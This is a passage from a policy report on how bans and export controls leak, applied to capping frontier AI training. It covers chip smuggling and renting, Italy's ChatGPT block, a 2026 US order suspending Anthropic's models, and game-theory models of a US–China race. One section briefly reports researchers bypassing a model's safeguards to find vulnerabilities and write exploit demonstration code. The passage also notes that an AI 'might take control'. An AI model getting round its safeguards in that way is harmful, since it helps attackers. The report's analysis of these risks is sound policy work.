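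Still, research output fell more than a third short of what was expected, even though the policy didn't make the research illegal. Scientists evidently need money and dislike legal uncertainty, and most of them can switch to another topic. The field didn't go underground either, because scientists have to publish their discoveries to get credit for them.

### A ban that mostly held

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Since then dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. But the United States has no federal law against it and a 2005 United Nations declaration isn't binding, so a determined team could probably have found somewhere to work. A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced proof, and nobody has shown one since. The technical obstacles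 have since shrunk, and researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018.

Bans on human cloning deserve only part of the credit for preventing it. Few people want a cloned child, and armies have no use for one. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts, so trying the technique on people would mean many failed pregnancies. Doctors and scientists condemn the idea almost unanimously, and anyone who succeeded would probably lose their career.

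Gene editing is cheaper and easier, and the same norms failed to prevent a violation at least once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. Most of his field learned of it only after the birth. Colleagues around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. No open industry followed, apparently because of the norms and the punishment.

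Researchers have also voluntarily paused work for short periods. In 1974 biologists agreed to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed after agreeing on safety rules at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California. That was a narrow pause in a small field, and everyone could expect it to end.

### What makes banned work move

Five factors seem to explain most of the difference between how bans on Bitcoin and cloning turned out: how easily the equipment moves, how visible the work is, how much it earns, whether another country will host it, and whether the people who could do it think it's wrong. These factors suggest that a ban would affect a frontier training run differently from a few researchers looking for better algorithms.

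| Factor | Frontier training run | Small-scale algorithm research |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Chips can travel, but a large new site takes about two years | A researcher can move within weeks or work remotely |
| Visibility | High, because the site needs so much power and cooling | Low until somebody publishes |
| Profit | Potentially enormous, but hard to collect in secret | Modest without the compute to exploit a discovery |
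| Willing hosts | Few countries have enough chips and power | Almost any country will do |
| Shared norms | Weak, since companies and states compete openly | Weak, since publishing better methods earns prestige |

Chinese miners were unusually experienced at moving because every year they took their machines from coal-rich Xinjiang to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season. Rauchs found that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 season. A mining machine also works mostly on its own and can stop whenever the power goes out. Chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, so their owner can't easily scatter them among barns and small dams. Philpot quotes an executive at the mining company Luxor who says that mines can power down instantly, which the AI capacity replacing them can't yet do.

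However, the two industries are starting to overlap. Mining companies have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing, and some are converting their sites for this work. A country with many old mining sites already has grid connections and buildings that a displaced AI developer could use, which might shorten the two-year wait. A developer could also rent chips that are already abroad.

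Profit probably did the most to keep Chinese mining going. Miners earn coins almost immediately, and buyers don't ask where the coins came from. The owner of an illegal frontier model would find it harder to profit, because selling access to millions of customers reveals that the model exists. Using the model inside a company or giving it to an army wouldn't reveal it, so a government could benefit from a secret model more easily than a business could. Venezuela is a small example. It reaffirmed its ban on mining in May 2026, yet mining there has grown, and Philpot reports that the state runs the overwhelming majority of it.

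Host countries can also change their minds. Kazakhstan welcomed cryptocurrency miners in 2021, suffered repeated power cuts by the end of the year, and then raised taxes and pursued unregistered operators. Its hashrate has now fallen to about 15 exahashes per second, and it is no longer among the top ten countries. A government that takes in displaced AI developers might also regret it when electricity bills rise, but probably only after they had trained some models.

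How much frontier training would move abroad depends largely on which country imposes the limit. If Britain banned it, developers could move the work to American data centres, and leakage might approach 100%. If America banned it, they would have few places to go, because most other countries rely on American chips, which Washington could stop supplying, and an American company is unlikely to move to China. An American limit would therefore probably leak much less than China's mining ban did, at least in the first year or two. The example of 60 and 40 units still applies, though, and China could end up ahead by continuing its own work.

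Algorithm research resembles stem-cell research more than it resembles mining. A national ban would probably stop much of it, because most researchers want salaries, colleagues and publications, which a ban would put at risk. The rest could move abroad or continue secretly on a few rented chips, and inspectors would rarely notice. Even a small amount of remaining research could have a large effect, since one published method helps everyone who has the hardware to use it.

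Algorithm research may become harder to move or hide as AI takes over more of it. A human researcher needs little equipment, but running thousands of AI researchers requires a data centre. The fastest algorithm research would then be nearly as hard to move or conceal as a training run, and only the slower human work would remain easy to hide.

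## What has happened when countries restricted AI

No country has capped frontier training, so nobody has observed how much of it would move abroad or continue in secret under a cap. Predictions rely on evidence from bans on other technologies or from the milder AI restrictions that governments have tried.

Some existing laws set thresholds for the computation used to train a model, but they don't limit how large a model a developer may train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶. Developers that exceed these thresholds take on extra duties, such as testing and reporting. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also used 10²⁶. According to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, developers would have needed authorisation to export the weights of closed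 models above that size to many countries. They could still have trained those models at home without authorisation.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using such data in training and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and brought it back on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

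In a paper that April, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the suspension as a natural experiment, comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Their data came from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass internet blocks rose at the same time.

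A later version of the study complicates the well-known figure of one half. Using daily data on more than 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. The suspension therefore had no single clear effect on output, and the later result is probably more reliable.

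The recovery in the first study doesn't show how many people bypassed the block, because some programmers presumably did so while others went back to working as they had a few months earlier. Search data can show growing interest in circumvention, but not how many people succeeded.

Italy restricted the use of a model that an American company had trained in the United States. The restriction didn't stop any training, so it couldn't push training into another country. The case is mainly evidence that people can easily get around a national block on an online service, and that a large developer will change its product fairly quickly to get back into a market of nearly 60 million people.

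### Europe's rules and the companies that stayed

The AI Act comes closer to a domestic limit, because it applies to European developers as well as foreign ones. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge the effects of these powers.

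Nobody seems to have measured any relocation of frontier training because of the Act, and there are good reasons to expect little. The EU has few frontier developers to lose. The Act's duties also depend mainly on where a company sells its model, so a French developer that moved its training to Texas would still have to comply to sell in the EU.

Product delays are easier to find. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July. Meta's AI assistant reached American users in September 2023 and Europeans 18 months later, in March 2025. Both companies were dealing with privacy regulators, and the AI Act wasn't yet in force for most of this period. The models existed throughout, and development continued elsewhere while Europeans waited for access.

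European companies have put more effort into changing the law than into leaving. In July 2025, more than 40 of them, including the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. A government that expects its rules to drive companies out may weaken those rules before any company leaves. The lack of an exodus from Europe is therefore weak evidence about what a much stricter rule would do.

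### Start-ups that left China

A few Chinese AI companies have moved abroad. The best-known is Manus, whose AI agent attracted worldwide attention in March 2025. It raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, and by the summer it had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Press reports said it took about 40 core technical staff of its roughly 120 employees and dismissed most of the others. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion.

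China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment, and in April the government ordered the parties to undo it. Evidently, a company can move its head office within months and still be within its home government's reach, especially if its founders are Chinese citizens with families and former businesses in China.

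Manus is a poor example of a company fleeing AI safety rules, because its reasons for moving had at least as much to do with American policy. The United States restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, and Anthropic, whose models Manus used, doesn't serve China. HeyGen, which makes AI videos, had earlier moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles and also had American investors to consider. Both moves were partly a side effect of American restrictions on China.

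Manus's move also involved little frontier work. It built its product on other companies' models, so it needed engineers and capital more than a huge data centre. The move supports the earlier conclusion that people relocate quickly, but it is little evidence of whether training runs would.

### Four years of American chip controls

Export restrictions have a longer record. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since tightened and loosened the rules.

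| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced AI chips | Tighter |
| November 2023 | Licences needed for companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Washington stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser, partly by accident |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | Looser |
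| 31 May 2026 | Guidance that the 2023 requirement still covers subsidiaries abroad | Tighter |
| 19 November 2026 | Controls on renting chips to Chinese companies, and on exports to five more countries | Tighter |

The episode that began in May 2025 arose from unclear rules and had little to do with smuggling. The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed some older guidance, so when the Trump administration stopped enforcing it, companies weren't sure whether Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia still needed licences. Quartz (2026) discusses whether such subsidiaries had been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are much faster than the H100, without the required licences. A spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, said the requirements had been in place since 2023. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, likewise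 reads the guidance of 31 May as clarifying an existing requirement, not imposing a new one.

It is unclear how many chips Chinese companies acquired this way in the intervening year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance also didn't require data centres to stop using the chips they already had. Some of what looks like leakage from the controls may therefore be chips companies bought openly, under rules the government had left unclear.

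In January 2026, the United States deliberately loosened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China. Officials had normally refused applications to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 there, but they now consider each application separately if the seller meets strict conditions, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Among other things, the seller must certify that there is enough supply for American customers, have a third party test the chips in the United States, and check who will use them, including remotely.

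### Renting chips abroad

For most of this period, Chinese companies could use chips they weren't allowed to import, as long as someone else owned them and kept them abroad. Earlier estimates in this report put the rented amount at about 670,000 H100-equivalents, and perhaps a million. The November 2026 rule is meant to close this gap. BIS (2026) says it brings remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments.

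According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Sites that share work over a network count as one. The requirement also applies if the owner later changes what the chips are used for.

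"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equal to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At half speed, 760 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. They could still have trained SK Telecom's 519-billion-parameter model in roughly five months, since that took about 73 days on at most 1,536 chips of the same generation. The threshold therefore allows for ordinary customers and second-rank models but rules out a frontier training run.

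The other half of the rule now requires exporters to get licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from this part if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt too. Washington may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

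If the higher of the two rental estimates is right, Chinese companies get about a third of their compute from abroad. With the lower one, it is about a quarter:

0.67 million ÷ (2 million in China + 0.67 million rented) = 25%

The rule could remove at most that much, and will probably remove less, because officials can grant licences and some uses are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". An owner that already has enough chips could accept that risk for a while, but most will want the next generation. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November that remote access "has been curtailed" (AsiaOne), but almost all of the 90 days remained, so he can only have meant the rules, not actual use.

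### How much the chip controls leaked

Smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Smuggled and rented chips together come to 1.33 million H100-equivalents, half of all the compute available to Chinese companies. Nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls, so we can't compare the chips that got through with those the controls stopped, and the half share doesn't measure how often the controls failed.

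China had about 1.34 million H100-equivalents that weren't smuggled. The table subtracts this from three guesses at what it would otherwise have had.

| China's compute without controls | Stopped by the controls | Replaced by smuggling | Replaced by smuggling and renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1.66 million | 40% | 80% |
| 4 million | 2.66 million | 25% | 50% |
| 6 million | 4.66 million | 14% | 29% |

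The lowest guess is a fifth of the world total at the start of 2026. That is close to the 20 to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that the company said came from China and other restricted countries before the controls tightened in 2023. The last column overstates leakage, because Chinese companies would have rented some foreign chips even without the controls, for instance to serve customers in Asia. But at the top of Epoch's range for smuggling, 1.6 million, smuggled chips alone would replace nearly everything the controls stopped in the first row.

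So the leakage rate could be anywhere from about a seventh to almost all. Roughly a quarter to a half for smuggling and renting together seems a reasonable guess, given how strongly Chinese demand for AI has grown, but it is only a guess. That would still be lower than the rate for China's ban on Bitcoin mining, which was probably well above half.

### Whether the controls slowed China or sped up its chip industry

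Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Supporters answer that the controls denied China the compute it needed. Both effects can be real, and their sizes can be compared, at least for now.

Huawei expects to sell every chip it can make, partly because Nvidia can't sell its best chips in China. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s this year, while Nvidia is making 23 million. Even if none of Huawei's chips would exist without the American controls, the controls would still have reduced China's supply as long as Chinese companies would otherwise have bought more than 4% of Nvidia's output, and they used to buy several times that share. Counting smaller Chinese chipmakers would raise the threshold somewhat, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

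Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, not money. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips but switched the training back to Nvidia's after persistent failures.

China was already trying to make its own chips before the controls began in 2022, and had set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and persuaded private companies to accept worse chips than they would otherwise have chosen. But despite this investment and urgency, China still lacks advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, which the United States and its allies also restrict. The restrictions on equipment may well matter more in the long run than those on finished chips, because without them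 Huawei would benefit much more from a protected market.

Chinese companies have ordered few H200s even though Washington allows the sales, according to Bessent, which complicates the critics' argument that selling American chips to China keeps it dependent on them. In January, the press reported that Chinese customs officers were turning H200s away, although Beijing later approved some purchases. If Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, it can limit imports itself, so looser American controls might do little to slow China's chip industry.

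Another explanation for the missing orders is that companies able to rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia had little reason to go through American testing and licensing for an older chip. If that was the main reason, H200 orders should rise once the November rule takes effect. They shouldn't if Beijing is the main obstacle, so next spring's sales may be better evidence about Chinese policy than this year's were.

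There is good evidence that the controls reduced China's compute, but weaker evidence that they lengthened the American lead in models, because nobody can observe the models that Chinese companies would have trained with more chips. The evidence also doesn't show how much worse, if at all, the controls made Chinese models.

### The June order against foreign users

In June 2026 the United States applied an export restriction to finished models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

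Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also argued that recalling models over such a narrow flaw would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everybody.

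The concern came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is right, foreign hackers could get this capability from other models despite the order, and leakage for it was close to 100% from the first day.

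The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and work on standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refuses more harmless requests. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the result as "alignment" with American interests.

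The order also affected other companies. OpenAI limited the first release of its next model to the United States, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because officials thought it had similar capabilities. The wider release followed in July.

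Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thinks the government may have wanted to block Fable 5 for everybody and used export law because it was available. The United States had no statute for recalling a dangerous model, but it had broad powers over what foreigners may receive. On that reading, the June order was a domestic limit on release, issued as an export restriction. It worked immediately because Anthropic obeyed, but it didn't stop Anthropic from training its next model. A long ban might have done so, because foreign employees are crucial to development at American labs. That is one reason Shamir correctly expected the order to be short.

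### How the allies reacted

The order made no exception for allies. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those cut off. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. Brussels had to negotiate with the White House for access to a private company's product. Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026) reports that the European Commission said such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners.

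French politicians called for faster support for Mistral. Gabriel Attal, a presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Politicians as politically far apart as Attal and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders wanted Europe to have more control over its own AI. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that when Washington limits access to its best models, other countries have a strong incentive to build their own or find less restrictive partners.

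That incentive existed before the order. PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026), published a week earlier on 5 June, reports that both the EU and Canada plan to depend less on foreign technology. The order can't have caused these plans, though it may have won them more support. The practical obstacles haven't changed. The Decoder points out that European AI companies have fallen behind and that Europe lacks large data centres and power generation.

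Shamir expected little economic harm in the short run, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and open-weight models were only months behind. Most European businesses don't need the best model. A longer ban would have done more harm if the gap between American models and the alternatives had grown, and cyberdefence would have suffered first.

He suggests that Europe build data centres that American labs need, so that Washington would have something to lose by cutting it off. A reader of the article replied that the June order applied to Anthropic wherever its servers were, so Anthropic would have to obey the American government even if Europe hosted all its chips. The reader is right about legal authority, but Europe could respond to a cutoff by switching off the chips, and that might make Washington hesitate.

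### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that month, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

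The American order in June cut foreigners off from using a model on American servers. The Chinese draft would allow that kind of use but control the transfer of the technology itself. The United States had planned to control exports of model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule, but it never enforced that control, and the November rule formally removed it.

The Chinese draft might have covered Manus, depending on what its engineers took with them, and it would give Beijing a clearer basis for stopping similar moves. It is less likely to keep Chinese AI from foreigners, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models and can't recall what is already public.

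The draft has had little time to produce results. ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* that exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. This might lead a company that was thinking of leaving to stay, or to leave sooner.

### What these cases can say about leakage

People got around restrictions on model use most quickly. Italians could look for ways to bypass a block, and users who lost Fable 5 could switch to a comparable model the same day. Chinese buyers got around chip restrictions more slowly and only in part, even though they had money, strong demand and four years to find other sources. This fits the earlier argument that large amounts of hardware are harder to move than people or software.

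The chip controls are also indirectly relevant to an American cap on training, because the licences that now keep chips from Chinese companies could also keep them from an American company's new subsidiary in Malaysia. Since November, the US government has also claimed some authority over who may rent the chips. China's experience suggests that some chips would get through, but a developer would probably struggle to assemble them quickly into a frontier cluster.

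That inference has a weak point. Chinese companies were trying to import compute into a country whose government wanted them to have it, while a displaced American developer would need a host country willing to anger Washington, and the only one with enough chips of its own is China. None of these cases shows whether an American company or its researchers would move there. They also don't show what Beijing would do if the United States capped its own training, because no American restriction so far has stopped American developers from training new models.

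Governments have also chosen restrictions that cost their own developers little. Italy restricted ChatGPT, a foreign product; Europe relaxed its timetable; and the US government ended its June order after 18 days. A cap that cost American companies hundreds of billions of dollars would give them far more reason to leave, lobby or cheat than any restriction described in this section.

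## Whether rival states would keep an agreement

If Washington offered Beijing a joint limit on frontier AI, each government would wonder whether the other would cheat. Past restrictions don't show whether they would, because none required American and Chinese developers to stop at the same time. But analysts can work out what each side would gain by cheating and how likely it would be to get caught.

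### Two hunters and a stag

People usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. An unenforced promise not to race is useless in this situation, because each side would break it even if certain that the other would keep it.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Half a stag is better than a rabbit, so a hunter should stay at his post if he expects his partner to stay, and go after a rabbit if he expects his partner to do that. Both outcomes are stable, so the hunters can keep an agreement to hunt the stag without anyone enforcing it, as long as they trust each other.

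Carlsmith thinks the race to superintelligence may be closer to a stag hunt. He imagines a country that sees a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%. He doesn't say how much the country cares about who leads afterward, so we can suppose it values a world order it leads at 1, one its rival leads at 0.2, a shared order at s, and extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to be first.

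| | The rival holds back | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 0.9 × s | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| The country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.29 |

The rival faces the same table in reverse, since it presumably thinks its own AI would be the safer one.

If the rival rushes, the country should rush too, because 0.29 is more than 0.08. If the rival holds back, the country should hold back only if 0.9s is more than 0.5, so s must be above about 0.56. When s is between about 0.32 and 0.56, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race but each would be tempted to break the agreement. When s is below about 0.32, neither would want an agreement.

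Even in a stag hunt, a country has to be fairly confident that its rival will hold back. If q is the probability that it will, restraint is the better choice when

q × 0.9s + (1 − q) × 0.08 > q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 0.29

| Value of a shared order (s) | Type of game | Confidence in the rival needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Both prefer to race | No level is enough |
| 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
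| 0.6 | Stag hunt | 84% |
| 0.8 | Stag hunt | 49% |
| 0.9 | Stag hunt | 40% |

Carlsmith puts the value of the shared order somewhere between the other two. At the midpoint, 0.6, the game is narrowly a stag hunt.

Countries need less trust in each other when an agreement offers both of them more. If both expected to be secure and prosperous under it, they could accept some doubt about each other's compliance. A country that expected the agreement to keep it in second place would want to be nearly certain of the other's compliance. Amodei's plan to keep export controls on China during a slowdown makes the deal worth less to Beijing, so Beijing would need more trust to accept it.

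Katzke and Futerman also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. They call the race a "trust dilemma", partly because they expect it to risk war as well as loss of control, which makes racing less attractive even to a country that cares mainly about its own power. Carlsmith adds that expectations can be self-fulfilling. A government that keeps announcing that its rival is bound to cheat gives the rival a reason to cheat.

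### If one government doesn't believe in the danger

A government that thinks the risk of extinction is zero expects a payoff of 1 from rushing alone, 0.6 if both countries rush, and s, the value it places on a shared order, if both hold back. It will rush as long as it would rather lead than share, and if s is 0.6, it gains nothing from an agreement. Its rival may take the danger very seriously, but the rival's best response to a country that will certainly rush is to rush as well, so one government that sees no risk is enough to start the race.

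This can happen even if a government gives the risk some credence. With s at 0.6 and the risk under mutual restraint still at 10%, holding back is the better response to a rival's restraint only if the government puts the chance of extinction from its own rush above 46%. With s at 0.8, the threshold is 28%.

Some people put the required risk much lower. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, answers a writer who had claimed that deterrence works only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the post's model, nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence. The critical risk is then

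(gain from winning) ÷ (gain from winning + loss from catastrophe)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the critical risk is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%. It reaches 50% only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good.

The two sets of numbers differ mainly in how much a country has to lose. When s is 0.6, winning adds 0.4 and extinction takes away 0.6, which gives a critical risk of 40%. The remaining six points come from the 10% risk that exists even if both hold back. When s is 0.9, extinction takes away nine times what winning adds, as in the post's example. So a government content with the world as it is should be cautious even if it thinks the danger is fairly small, while one that thinks it is losing ground has more reason to gamble. A commenter on the post adds that a leader may personally hope for a superintelligence that cures ageing, which would make winning more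 attractive to that leader than to the country.

It isn't clear how seriously either government takes loss of control. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk in a recent speech, according to the same post, while President Trump has said that a smart president is the only safeguard the United States needs. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. But a government that dismisses loss of control might still have other reasons to accept limits, and Carlsmith mentions the fear that a rival will achieve military supremacy, the danger of a war to prevent that, and bioterrorism.

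### What makes a race more dangerous

RAND, an American research organisation, has a more general model. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If one country accelerates and the other doesn't, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

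(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose that coming first is worth 100 to a country and coming second is worth 40, and that a cautious country has a 30% chance of beating one that accelerates. If two evenly matched countries are both cautious, each has a 50% chance of coming first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 70%, a gain worth 0.2 × 60 = 12. Mutual caution is stable if the expected damage from accelerating is more than 12, but if it is less, both countries accelerate.

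Sharing the benefits reduces the temptation to accelerate. If the country that came second could expect 70 instead of 40, accelerating would be worth only 6, and an agreement would hold at half the level of danger. The bargain that might bring middle powers into an agreement could therefore also help keep the two leaders in it, if each believed that the winner would share.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which is doubtful for the United States and China. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a series of similar games to include risks that build up over time, and finds that such risks could create conditions for cooperation.

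An older model treats safety as a matter of degree. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give each competing team a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and let it choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If n teams compete and none of them knows how capable anyone is, the chance of disaster is

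1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

or zero if this comes out negative. With μ at 1 and enmity at its highest, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five produce 80%. If the two teams are only half as hostile, the chance falls to zero. This is a simple argument for starting with an agreement between the two leaders before other countries catch up, and for not treating their relationship as separate from AI safety.

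The model also suggests that inspections could increase the risk. If the two hostile teams know exactly how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close competitor has to cut back on safety to stay ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, finds that information about capabilities can either raise or lower the risk, and that states compete less when they discover they are far apart.

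In both models, the competitors learn about each other's capabilities, but an inspector could confirm that a data centre is switched off without learning how good its owner's models are. A treaty should probably have inspectors collect as much information as possible about compliance and as little as possible about capabilities.

The country that is behind won't necessarily be the reckless one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines when states use a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. This is mildly reassuring about China, as long as the rivalry doesn't get much worse.

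### A game that ends when somebody wins

Countries often keep agreements because they will have to deal with each other again. A country that cheats on a trade deal this year may get no deal next year. Game theorists have shown that the prospect of future dealings can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the game has no known end and the players care enough about the future.

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, another blog post, argues that this can't work for superintelligence. The first country to pass a certain level of capability would improve so quickly that nobody could catch up, so there would be no next round in which to punish it. The post also argues that since no country can rule out secret cheating, each should choose the policy it would regret least in the worst case. It concludes that every country should cheat, because getting caught would lead to sanctions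 or perhaps air strikes, which are bad but finite, while a country that paused as its rival won would be subordinate forever.

A commenter replies that a country that cheats may lose too, because the AI itself might take control. The commenter adds that people would learn more during a pause and so have a better chance of keeping control, which gives even a selfish country a reason to wait. The post's author concedes that cheating would then be a gamble, but maintains that nobody could tell whether a rival was using its chips for safety research or to cheat.

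The commenter's point matters a great deal under Carlsmith's numbers. A country that holds back while its rival rushes gets 0.08 instead of 0.29, a regret of 0.21. A country that rushes when its rival would have held back gets 0.5 instead of 0.9s. If s is 0.8, that is a regret of 0.22, so the two choices have about the same worst regret. The case for cheating is strong only if the winner is fairly sure to stay in control.

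The argument also assumes that nobody can respond before the cheat wins. Abraham and colleagues have a version of their model in which the countries choose again every round until somebody builds AGI. Suppose that each country responds to cheating by accelerating in the next round, and that what they earn in the meantime doesn't depend on their pace. An agreement then holds if

c > (chance that AGI arrives before the rival can respond) × (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

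In the example above, accelerating was worth 12. If there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds, cheating is worth only 1.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to deter it. Discovering a violation within weeks could therefore matter more than punishing it severely.

Two things could make cheating more attractive again. Companies already make a lot of money from advancing quickly, so a country that accelerates may also earn more in the meantime. And if AI takes over AI research, a country that cheats might need much less time to win.

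### What outsiders can count and see

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. Tests of what it can do are also often unreliable, so most proposals for verification count chips instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals and divides verification into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, checking what declared chips are doing, and finding undeclared chips.

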